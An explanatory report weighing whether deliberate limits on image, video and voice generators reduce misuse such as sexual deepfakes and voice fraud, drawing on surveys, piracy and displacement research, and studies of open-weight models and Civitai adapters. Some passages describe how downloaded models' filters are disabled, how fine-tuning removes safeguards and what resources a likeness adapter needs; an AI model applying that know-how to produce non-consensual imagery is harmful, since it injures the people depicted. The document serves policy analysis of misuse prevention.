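# Deliberate capability limits in image, video and voice generators: do they reduce misuse?

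## How image, video and voice generators are released and limited

Image, video and voice generators are AI systems that produce pictures, film clips or speech on request. The companies that sell them often deliberately withhold some of the systems' capabilities from some or all users. Such a restriction is called a capability limit, or throttle. A video service may limit every clip to a few seconds, or reserve its sharpest output for certain customers. An image service may refuse to draw a named politician, and a speech service may refuse to imitate a voice from a recording.

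Supporters of capability limits expect them to reduce abuse, such as fake sexual images of real people and phone fraud with copied voices. Sceptics reply that anyone refused by one product can download a different model that has no limits. Which side is right depends on where in a system a limit sits, because that determines whether users can remove it, and on how abusers respond to it.

### What the systems take in and give out

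A text-to-image system takes a written description, called the prompt, and returns a picture. Most current systems are diffusion models. During training, such a model adds noise to images and learns to reverse the process (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025, *Deepfakes on Demand*). It can then start from noise and remove it until a picture that fits the prompt remains.

Image-to-video generators turn a still picture into a video clip, usually with a line of text describing what should happen. If the picture is a photograph of a real person, the clip can show that person doing something they never did. Text-to-video generators make a clip from a text prompt alone. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of video models from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers both.

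Voice cloning takes a text and a short recording of a person, and produces new speech that sounds like that person. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a speech model from the French company Mistral AI in which an encoder converts 3 to 30 seconds of reference audio into tokens, discrete codes for the content and sound of the speech. The main model takes these tokens and the text and generates tokens for the new speech, which a decoder turns into a waveform. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes models that can also clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and their developers released these models under a permissive licence.

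### Hosted products and open-weight models

A hosted product runs on its maker's servers. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API (which lets other software send requests), and the maker can filter all requests, close accounts and change the rules at any time. The maker can also withdraw the product from everyone, as OpenAI did in 2026 with the app for its video generator Sora.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, then run the model on their own machine and alter it as they like. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and Wan are examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out a scale of release options. It starts with models that no outsider can use, then moves through hosted access, API access and access that lets customers retrain the model on the maker's servers, to the various forms of open release.

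Publishing a model's weights for download is the one release step that nobody can reverse. A model host (a website such as Civitai or Hugging Face where people download models) can delete its copy. This is a real obstacle for casual users, but copies on private machines remain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI language models. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI could not fix a problem with gpt-oss-120b this way, because it published that model's weights.

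Users can also teach an open-weight model things its developer left out by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples. A form of fine-tuning that needs less computation produces an adapter, a small add-on file that teaches the model one new subject, such as a person's face. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A consumer-grade computer can do this, and the resulting file is easy to share. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, most of them on Civitai, made to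 depict identifiable people.

### Where a limit can sit

A maker can place a limit at any of six points between the training of a model and the customer's screen.

| Place | What the maker does there | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes material that the model should not learn to reproduce | Lasts until someone retrains the model on such material |
| The model itself | Trains the model to suppress some outputs, or withholds a component | Retraining can undo the suppression; a withheld component stays missing until someone supplies a substitute |
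| Request filter | Checks the prompt or the uploaded file before generation | Users can switch it off |
| Output filter | Checks the finished picture, clip or recording | Users can switch it off |
| Product menu | Chooses which lengths, resolutions and functions to offer | Does not apply, since the menu belongs to the service |
| Account tier | Chooses which customers get which functions | Does not apply, since there are no accounts |

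DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released as a hosted product in April 2022, had limits at several of these points. According to OpenAI's own account, cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the company removed sexual material from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, screened the finished images, required registration with a verified email address and suspended suspicious users. If OpenAI had published the weights, only the filtering of the training data would still have applied to copies that people ran themselves.

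Filters usually rely on a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks those that break the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering on hosted products "a very effective way" to reduce misuse, though it notes that some attacks get past it. When a model is downloaded, the classifier runs on the user's own computer, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable.

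Limits last longest when developers build them into the training data. A model trained on few sexual images has little ability to make them, so a user has to add that ability rather than unlock it. But Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work onerous. They also report, mostly from language models, that removing whole fields of knowledge has held up better than removing narrow behaviours. Nudity in an image generator is not clearly one or the other.

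Several speech developers have tried withholding a component. ByteDance published its MegaTTS 3 model without the parameters of the encoder that voice cloning requires, "for security issues", and offered to process submitted voices itself after checking them. Kyutai (2025), a French laboratory, withheld the cloning function of an open speech model "to prevent abuse". Its later, smaller model, Pocket TTS, can clone a voice from any audio sample on the user's own machine. Withholding a component therefore limits one release, and the same developer may include that component in a later one.

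Menus and account tiers are the easiest limits to impose and to change. OpenAI lets only eligible customers create a synthetic voice from a recording, and asks for a second recording in which the speaker agrees to it. This is a consent check, a step requiring the person depicted or copied to prove or declare agreement. These limits apply only to the channel where the maker sets them. For example, xAI reserves the creation of custom voices by API for enterprise customers but offers up to 30 free in its web console. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes the general point that one model can have several interfaces, so closing one leaves the capability available through the others.

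### The four limits at issue

Four kinds of limit matter most for media generators. A length limit caps how long a clip can be, and a resolution limit caps how many pixels a picture or frame can have, which limits its sharpness. A likeness limit blocks depictions of real people or requires a consent check first. A voice-cloning limit blocks the copying of voices, requires a consent check first, or restricts the feature to certain customers.

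Caps on length and resolution apply to every user, whatever the clip shows. The other two limits target a particular act, so they need a working definition of likeness. Broadly, a likeness is the recognisable face, body or voice of a real person. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, reviewed more than a century of court cases on visual likeness and found no objective test. A picture counts as a likeness if viewers are likely to wonder whether it shows the real person. A filter has to approximate that judgement automatically, and a list of famous names will not cover a private individual whose photograph someone uploads.

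Watermarks embed a hidden signal in a file so that software can later recognise it as AI-generated, but they do not limit what users can generate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a United States law whose removal duty took effect in May 2026, requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. It restricts distribution but does not limit the generator. How much harm takedown can prevent depends on when the harm occurs. Bariach and colleagues argue that most harms from a generated likeness arise only when someone distributes it. Ding and colleagues count making an intimate image without consent as abuse in itself, and on that view takedown comes too late to prevent the abuse.

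Some restrictions exist only because the technology or the budget allows no more. The first DALL-E produced low-resolution images because it could do no better. When OpenAI announced the end of Sora, it told Engadget that the reasons were focus and growing demand for computing power, and did not mention safety (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Other cases are hard to classify from outside. The public weights of Mistral's speech model lack the encoder for new voices, according to vLLM's deployment guide, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*. Mistral AI's own page for the model, also titled *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, gives no safety reason and directs customers who want other voices to the company's hosted studio. Mistral may have left the encoder out as a precaution or to sell its hosted service. The motive doesn't change whether a limit reduces misuse, but it does affect how to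 interpret a release history. For example, if a cap on clip length rises whenever computing gets cheaper, it was probably never a safety measure.

### What each misuse needs from a tool

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or undressed pictures or video of a person, made or shared without their consent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had generated such images of them. The abuser needs a tool that will reproduce a specific person, often a private individual, and produce sexual content. A single still image is enough, so a cap on the length of video clips does not prevent abuse that uses pictures.

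Only some child sexual abuse material involves an identifiable child. Kamachee and colleagues quote the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, as saying that AI videos often include "real and recognisable child victims". Limits on generating real people's likenesses can apply to those cases. For the rest, the relevant limit is on sexual content, applied through the training data or filters. Labels and watermarks help little, because the material does harm even when everyone knows it is synthetic.

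Political deception needs a recognisable public figure and an audience that at least briefly believes what it sees or hears. Bariach and colleagues mention generated pictures of Pope Francis meeting "satanic priests", which fed conspiracy theories online. Generators can often depict public figures without an adapter because labelled photographs of them are common in training data. Blocking names at the request filter is therefore more relevant here than for private victims. The sharpness and length of the output may also matter, though a still image or a few seconds of speech can be enough to mislead.

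Voice fraud requires less than other kinds of misuse: a short recording of an executive or a relative, a tool that will clone the voice, and a victim who will act on the call. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. Limits on image and video generators can't hinder this fraud unless the fraudster also wants to appear on screen.

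### Displacement

A limit that stops someone in one product may only send them to another. Displacement is the share of the misuse prevented in one place that reappears in another, and it gives a simple sum:

**net reduction = misuse prevented in the limited tool − misuse that reappears elsewhere**

If *P* is the amount prevented and *d* is the displacement rate, the net reduction is *P* × (1 − *d*).

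In an invented example, users of a hosted image service make 1,000 abusive pictures a month. The company then limits the generation of real people's likenesses, and the number falls to 200, so the limit has prevented 800 abusive pictures a month in that tool.

| Displacement rate | Pictures that reappear elsewhere | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 800 | 0 |

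The company's logs would look the same in all three rows, because they record the fall from 1,000 to 200 but not what the former users did next.

The rate depends largely on friction, meaning the time, money, skill or risk that a limit adds to an act without making it impossible. A teenager who would have typed one sentence into an app may not bother to set up a downloaded model, but a committed abuser may already have one. The rate can exceed 1 if people who move to a tool without limits then make more than they did before.

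The claim that limits are irrelevant can thus mean either that displacement is close to 1, so nearly everything a limit prevents happens somewhere else instead, or that the limited tool was never much abused. If the invented service had produced only 10 abusive pictures a month while other tools produced 100,000, a perfect limit with no displacement would prevent only those 10. Testing the first claim requires tracking people from one tool to the next, while testing the second requires knowing how many abusive pictures the tool would have produced without its limit.

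That second count is hard to get because many hosted products have had limits since launch. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 successfully and at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Its limits may have prevented a great deal of this misuse, or few abusers may have tried it because Stable Diffusion, with downloadable weights and a filter that users could remove, came out four months later.

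## The case that limits reduce misuse

Defenders of capability limits accept that other tools exist, but they expect most people refused by one product to give up rather than look for another, which would keep the displacement rate well below 1. Kamachee and colleagues make this case in reply to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that one company's precautions are worthless once another has released a capable model without them. They focus on model hosts and developers of open-weight video models, but most of their reasoning also applies to hosted products.

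The case has four premises. First, many abusers act on impulse and lack technical skill, and many are teenagers. Second, small obstacles are enough to put such people off. Third, the tools that are easiest to use and reach the most people are hosted, so their makers can add those obstacles. Fourth, the early choices of large firms shape what later developers and users treat as normal, and the safeguards they adopt let the law target people who deliberately get around them.

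### Who makes sexual deepfakes

Most research on abusers concerns sexual deepfakes, meaning fake sexual images or videos of real people. Kamachee and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of perpetrators are teenagers, but they cite only one article, on deepfake bullying in schools.

Surveys give more support to the idea that abusers act on impulse than to the idea that they are teenagers. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024. About 2%, or 24 people, said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. With so few people, any further detail about them is only a rough indication. Their reasons included a dare, revenge on a bully, sexual pleasure and, for one 15-year-old boy, "Just to see what it would look like."

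Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Nearly one in five had made sexual AI imagery or knew someone who had. This figure includes teens who only knew someone who had made it, so it doesn't contradict Thorn's 2%.

*AI altered explicit imagery abuse* (G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido, 2026) surveyed 1,210 people aged 16 to 29 in Spain. Of those aged 16 to 19, 6% said they had made fake sexual content of someone close to them, compared with 15% of those aged 20 to 24 and 14% of those aged 25 to 29. This contradicted the paper's expectation that the youngest would offend most. After adjustment for gender, education and sexual orientation, the odds for each older group were about 2.7 times those for the teenagers. The survey asked whether respondents had ever done this, which gave older people more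 years to report, and it included nobody under 16. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that this is mainly a problem of schoolchildren.

The same survey suggests that many offenders give the act little thought. G. Lorca and Puente-Bienvenido analysed the motives of respondents who admitted to some form of online sexual violence and found two main patterns. One was seeking attention, trolling or flirting, and the other was not thinking about the consequences. Flynn et al. (2025), in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia and also stress how easy the tools are to find and use.

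A count of abusers can mislead, however, because a few people may make most of the images. For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience examined one hour of abusive requests to xAI's chatbot Grok and traced a substantial share to prolific repeat posters. Suppose that 90 casual abusers make one picture each and 10 committed ones make 50 each. A limit that stops every casual abuser and no committed one removes 90% of the abusers but only 90 of the 590 pictures, about 15%. The limit could look more successful if we counted victims instead of pictures, because it might spare 90 people if each casual abuser had targeted a different classmate or colleague.

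### Piracy as a test of small costs

Kamachee and colleagues cite digital piracy as evidence that small obstacles deter people. They report that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though anyone determined to find a pirated film can still find one. Their source is a 2023 memo that Michael Smith, a professor of information systems, wrote for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

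The upper figure originally comes from Reimers (2016), *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*. She compared sales of books before and after a company began to protect them from piracy, with unprotected books as the baseline. Sales of protected e-books rose by more than 14%. Most of the gain came from preventing casual infringement rather than professional piracy, as the friction argument predicts.

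A randomised experiment gave a weaker result. Hardy, Krawczyk and Tyrowicz (2025), in *Internet “piracy” and book sales*, divided 239 titles from Polish publishers into two groups and had an agency send takedown notices for one group for a year. Pirated copies of the protected books became scarcer and took longer to find. Sales of those books were about 5% higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A second analysis, which started from the results of earlier piracy studies, put the gain at about 9%. That figure partly reflects the earlier studies, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

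Smith's memo also covers the blocking of pirate sites in Britain, which is a closer parallel to a limit in one product. Legal viewing did not rise when internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, because users moved to other pirate sites. But use of legal subscription services rose by 7 to 12% when providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* reports that after the 2013 block, visits to paid streaming services increased most among the heaviest users of the blocked sites, by 23.6%, compared with 3.5% among the lightest users.

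If generators work the same way, one company may achieve little by limiting its product while its competitors do nothing. Misuse would fall once most of the easy tools had similar limits, even if some tools had none.

Limits on generators may not work the same way. The piracy studies measured legal purchases, and a 14% rise in sales doesn't mean a 14% fall in piracy. A frustrated pirate can buy the film, but someone who wants a nude picture of a classmate has no lawful alternative. The studies don't show whether this difference makes friction more effective, because a person acting on a dare may drop the idea, or less effective, because the only substitute is another abusive tool.

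The comparison with book piracy is even weaker for voice fraud. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of dollars has more to gain than a pirate who saves the price of a book, and so has good reason to spend an afternoon finding another voice-cloning tool.

Some obstacles are also too small to deter even children. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of American minors surveyed in late 2025 had used an app, website or platform before reaching its minimum age. Of those who got round an age limit, 63% had misrepresented their age, for example with a false birthday. A consent check that only asks users to tick a box would probably be no more effective.

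### What criminologists have found about displacement

Situational crime prevention makes an offence harder or riskier to commit, for example with better locks or identity checks, instead of trying to change the offender. Critics have long objected that offenders will go elsewhere. Criminologists have studied this effect, called displacement, for decades, mainly to evaluate situational crime prevention.

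*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 separate checks for displacement or its opposite. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, presents these results alongside those of two earlier reviews, Eck (1993) and Hesseling (1994).

| Review | Evaluations | Little or no displacement | Displacement |
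|---|---|---|---|
| Eck | 33 | 30 | 3, all substantial |
| Hesseling | 55 | 22, with none at all | 33, of any size |
| Guerette and Bowers | 102 | No sign in 74% of checks | Some sign in 26% of checks |

These counts do not show whether displacement was total or partial. Guerette and Bowers came closer to measuring this in 13 evaluations, where they had enough data to subtract the crime that moved nearby from the crime prevented. When crime did move, less tended to move than was prevented, so the projects still reduced crime on average.

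An abuser who switches to another generator commits the same offence by a different method, which criminologists call tactical displacement. Guerette and Bowers found signs of it in 11 of 49 checks (22%).

They also found the opposite of displacement, a fall in crimes that a measure did not directly target, in 27% of all checks. Clarke and Weisburd call this "diffusion of benefits" in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* and explain it partly by offenders' uncertainty about how far the added risk extends. Similarly, someone whose account one company has closed might assume that other companies are watching too.

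These results come mostly from streets, shops and housing estates. Offenders prefer places and methods they know, so displacement becomes less likely the further they would have to go. On the internet, they may be able to find an unfamiliar tool with a single search. The percentages are also approximate, since Guerette and Bowers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the true rate may be higher. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

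The Center also reports that opportunists tend to stop when an offence becomes harder, while career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another way. This suggests that limits should work better against a teenager acting on a dare than against a gang that clones voices. However, people who offend for money do not always find another way. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and evaluators found no sign that offenders had moved to other crimes.

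### How far hosted tools reach

Friction in hosted products can help only if casual abusers use those products. Thorn's data on young makers offer a little evidence that such people use whatever tools are easy to find. Of the 24 makers, 71% had learned of their tools through social media and 53% through a search engine, and 70% had downloaded an app from their device's app store. Kamachee and colleagues cite the analysis firm Graphika, which found that 34 providers of fake intimate images drew more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023.

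But most of these providers are not the companies whose limits are in question. According to Kamachee and colleagues, after Stable Diffusion was released, other developers built dozens of "nudify" services that let people without technical skills make such images within minutes. Only the operator of a service has to do the work of installing and adapting an open-weight model. A skilled person can also make images on request, as a small core of producers does on the message board 4chan.

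This is a serious problem for the friction argument. A teenager whom ChatGPT refuses doesn't need to learn how to run a model, because someone else has already set one up on a website. The effort that matters is finding that website or asking a stranger for the picture, and the company that refused the teenager has little control over either.

Defenders can answer that the services depend on other companies. An operator needs a base model and usually a model host, and Kamachee and colleagues call developers and hosts "critical bottlenecks" in the supply. Customers also have to find the service, and Thorn recommends that app stores and search engines restrict access to such tools. This answer is persuasive, but it implies that limits in the best-known generators will not do much unless other companies take similar action, as with the pirate sites.

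CIR offers more direct evidence for limits in mainstream products. It notes that by January 2026, ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana, which both had basic safeguards, had been "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok. However, Grok posted its pictures publicly on the social network X, while other products return theirs privately to the user, so part of the difference may be in how much abuse outsiders could see.

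### Early choices, norms and the law

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available tools set expectations for those that follow. Their example is LAION-5B, a large collection of web images that developers use to train models. Its makers introduced it in March 2022, a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and the makers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then, developers had trained many models on the original, and some are still in common use.

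The example shows that a careless early choice can last for years, but not that other developers will copy a careful one. OpenAI's limits on DALL-E 2 did not lead Stability AI to put comparable limits on Stable Diffusion. Stability AI later filtered sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, but many video developers have shown little interest in such precautions. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models, and only one, for Nvidia's Cosmos, discussed safeguards added after training.

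Developers stage a release to learn about misuse before they make a choice they can't reverse. OpenAI made the idea widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it published in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, because it feared misuse. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, described a gradient of options between closed and open models. Kamachee and colleagues draw on her work to propose that a developer try each hosted option in turn, then publish some of the model's layers, and only then consider publishing the rest. At each step the developer can watch for misuse and fix the model. Kamachee and colleagues accept that this would burden small developers and academics more than large companies. None of the ten technical reports mentions doing it.

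Some people might learn from a familiar product's refusal that making sexual deepfakes without consent is abusive. In Thorn's 2025 report, 84% of young people said deepfake nudes harm the person depicted. But Turner reported a British police-commissioned survey of 1,700 people in which one in four saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it. Neither survey tested whether refusals change these attitudes.

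If most products have safeguards, a court can ask why one developer left them out. Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025 already lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used for deepfakes if it lacked "reasonable safeguards". Safeguards can also help identify individual abusers. CIR points out that paying customers leave billing details, which makes them easier to trace and to keep out after a ban.

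So far, the people who make the images have rarely faced legal consequences. None of the ten perpetrators whom Flynn et al. interviewed had faced any, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, and victims described little or no recourse even after going to the police.

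## The case that open-weight models make limits irrelevant

In a *Prospect* article about OpenAI's Sora, media and technology scholar Ethan Zuckerman wrote that he expected governments to respond to political deepfakes by requiring watermarks, but warned that "such controls can easily be bypassed in open-source versions" of the big models. The same reasoning applies to capability limits.

Proponents of this argument say that nobody can recall published weights, and that anyone who downloads them can switch off the filters that came with them. They add that the models are good enough for abuse, and that operators have built paid websites around them for customers with no technical skill. They conclude that a limit on a hosted product only moves people to another tool, so the displacement rate is close to 1. The points about weights and filters are hard to dispute, but there is much less evidence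 that nearly everyone blocked by a limit switches to another tool.

### Weights and filters

Some developers themselves accept that controls are harder to enforce once a model's weights are public. The Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of its video model H3 in August 2026, under a licence that excludes users in the European Union, Britain, South Korea and the United States unless they apply for permission. Anyone in those places can still use the hosted version. MiniMax explains in *Any License Question Ask here!* that it can enforce content controls and protections for minors on its own servers, but that this becomes much harder once other people run and modify the model. It also cites unsettled regulation and a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. The licence may deter a business that fears a lawsuit, but it does not stop the model from working on a private machine in an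 excluded country.

Stability AI ran a beta test of Stable Diffusion 1.0, then released it with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that none of this was a substantial barrier to misuse. When Stability AI trained version 2.0 on filtered data three months later, people who wanted sexual images complained online about the new version and kept using the old one. If the model had been available only as a hosted product, Stability AI could have retired the old version.

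Many artists value open models for this permanence. Domus' *Sora’s shutdown shows we no longer own our creative tools* (2026) describes users who found one afternoon that Sora no longer existed, and argues that only downloadable models offer real ownership. Anyone who keeps a copy of a model, including an abuser, can continue to use it.

### From Stable Diffusion to Wan

Early abusers of Stable Diffusion mostly made pictures of celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the later abuse of private individuals' likenesses to personalisation methods, which teach a model to depict one particular person. DreamBooth, released in September 2022, needed only three to five pictures of that person. Adapters later made personalisation cheaper. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) add in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that new graphical interfaces let people personalise models without advanced technical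 skills.

Civitai opened in November 2022 and became the main place to share the results. According to Wagner and Cetinic, it held about 221,000 adapters by January 2025, and about 15% of them copied real people. They also found that the share of the site's pictures that Civitai rated as not suitable for all ages rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Most of those pictures may not show real people, so the rise suggests what the community wanted from the tools but does not measure abuse.

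In August 2024 the German company Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image model that produced better images than earlier open models and was cheaper to adapt. Open video models followed, with LTX-Video from the Israeli company Lightricks and HunyuanVideo from China's Tencent in late 2024, and Wan 2.1 from Alibaba in early 2025. Newswit's *Alibaba Cloud Open Sources its AI Models for Video Generation* reproduces the announcement of four Wan 2.1 models, two of which animate a still picture. Kamachee and colleagues found that by late 2025 Wan was the leading model family in online communities that make sexual AI video.

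Alibaba has since stopped openly releasing its best video models. Wan 3.0, released in August 2026, is available only as a hosted product. The company last released a video flagship openly in July 2025, with Wan 2.2, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*.

MiniMax launched its video model H3 on 31 July 2026 and published the weights three days later, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026). The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that MiniMax kept back two components, one that raises the resolution and one that prepares prompts and reference material. People who run H3 themselves get at most 768p, a little above basic high definition. In October, Pika Labs released its own open model based on H3, according to gen-ai.news'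 *Pika-Labs releases Pika-H3-Flex open weights on Hugging Face* (2026).

### How far open models trail hosted ones

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, shows people two outputs for the same request and asks which they prefer, without telling them which model made which. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. On the usual Elo scale, if model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the expected share of voters who prefer A is

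**1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))**

A model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a model with an equal rating, and about 76% against one rated 200 points lower. The gaps within each ranking are informative, but ratings from different rankings are not comparable.

The table uses three Artificial Analysis rankings: the *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* as it stood before H3, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* for image-to-video, and the *Text to Image Leaderboard*. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the ratings.

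| Ranking | Best open-weight model | Leading hosted rival | Voters expected to prefer the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video, spring 2026 | LTX-2.3 Fast, 976 | Seedance 2.0, 1,211 | 79% |
| Image-to-video, autumn 2026 | MiniMax H3, 1,140 | Seedance 2.5, 1,138 | 50% |
| Text-to-image, autumn 2026 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1,035 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, 1,195 | 72% |

One model, MiniMax's H3, closed the wide gap between open and proprietary video generators within a few months. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks only open models, H3 scores 1,159 and Pika's derivative of it scores 1,124, while the best model from any other family, LTX-2.5 Fast, scores 939. If MiniMax had kept H3 on its own servers, as Alibaba did with Wan 3.0, open video models would still be far behind.

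The lead changed hands again in November, when the Chinese start-up Sand.ai launched MAGI-2 and took first place in image-to-video. According to *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Sand.ai had not released the weights at launch but plans to do so as soon as possible.

Open image models remain clearly behind the best hosted ones. The top-rated open model comes from Alibaba, which keeps its higher-rated Qwen-Image-3.0 models on its own servers. The gap in any given year therefore depends partly on which models companies choose to release openly.

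For many kinds of abuse, though, a picture only has to be good enough to humiliate or deceive, so an open model's gap to the best hosted model matters little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 now comes last of 165 entries in the image ranking, with a rating of 455, and the original open Flux model comes 129th. Both belong to model families that people used to build thousands of models that generate images of real women. Those people often used modified versions, which may produce better pictures than the originals, but the originals' low rank still shows how little the quality of today's best models matters for making fake nude pictures.

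Quality matters more for a long, convincing video with sound. The hosted model Seedance 2.0 came out in March 2026, and the first open model to match it, H3, came out at the end of July. A limit on what Seedance could show would have been beneficial for about four months, because it would have withheld something that open models could not yet offer.

### Almost 35,000 models of real people

The best evidence that people use open models to copy real individuals comes from Hawkins and colleagues. They used Civitai's public data to collect every model variant that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 variants, downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Four in five were tagged as LoRA adapters.

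Uploads grew throughout the period and jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released. In December 2024 alone, users added almost 2,400. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the rise, but data on Flux adapters also suggest a link. By December, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai targeted identifiable people.

For the second part, the researchers hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women. Nearly all of these variants were on Civitai, and fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face, although it hosted about a third of the sample.

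Most of the popular targets were famous. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity variants, 46 depicted people who work in film or television, 25 musicians, 14 adult performers and 13 internet personalities. But more than 1,000 variants had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of those subjects had fewer than 10,000 followers.

Hawkins and colleagues report that making a model variant that depicts a particular person can take as little as 20 pictures of that person, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They took these figures from creators' descriptions and online tutorials and did not train any models themselves. Some of the most popular variants used around 200 pictures, so 20 may not give the best results.

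The number of variants used to make sexual images is harder to estimate. About 15% had the tag "sexy", and only 0.3% had "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid explicit labels. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not check what the variants produced.

Wagner and Cetinic identified models of real people mainly through a marker in Civitai's own data, not the creators' "Celebrity" tag. These models made up 15 percent of 221,000 adapters, or about 33,000, which is close to Hawkins and colleagues' count. Both studies covered only Civitai, so they can't show how many such models exist elsewhere, and both end before the site banned models of real people in May 2025.

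Even so, the study shows that open tools for copying real people were plentiful and in demand, and that a small group uploaded a large share of them. Only 2,804 users had uploaded a celebrity variant. One of them had uploaded 975, and half had uploaded just one.

### Nudify services

Few people need to learn any of this, because others sell the result. A "nudify" service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Studies cited by Ding and colleagues describe services that also put the person into sexual scenes, and find that the victims are mostly young women. The customer only has to upload a picture, perhaps from a school yearbook or a social media account.

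These services are older than Stable Diffusion. DeepNude, an app from 2019, had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce pictures of men because its developer had trained it only on pictures of women. Ding and colleagues describe today's market as a multi-million-dollar economy. Graphika counted 24 million visitors in September 2023. Kamachee and colleagues also cite its finding that 52 groups on the messaging app Telegram offered such services and had at least a million users. Graphika also found that spam links advertising the services had increased by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. Visits are not purchases, and one person may use several sites, so these numbers measure interest better than output.

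Computing is so cheap that its cost is unlikely to keep anyone out of the nudify business. In Artificial Analysis' image ranking, a fast version of the open model FLUX.2 costs $8 per 1,000 pictures, less than a cent each. Video from Pika's version of H3 costs $2.10 a minute, or 35 cents for ten seconds. These are rates for ordinary customers of legitimate companies, and a nudify operator also has to pay for advertising, payment processing and new web addresses when old ones close.

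Less is known about which models nudify services run. Kamachee and colleagues trace the general supply chain but don't match particular services to particular models. This gap matters for the irrelevance argument because abusers can also reach hosted models through an API, as Ding and colleagues note. If a nudify service secretly sends its customers' photographs to a company that hosts a model, that company's filters and account checks could shut the service down, but they can't if the service runs an open model on rented machines.

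### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) take a more careful approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They assess an open model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. An assessor first specifies the threat, then works out how serious it would be without open models and what defences already exist. The assessor then gathers evidence of the added risk, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

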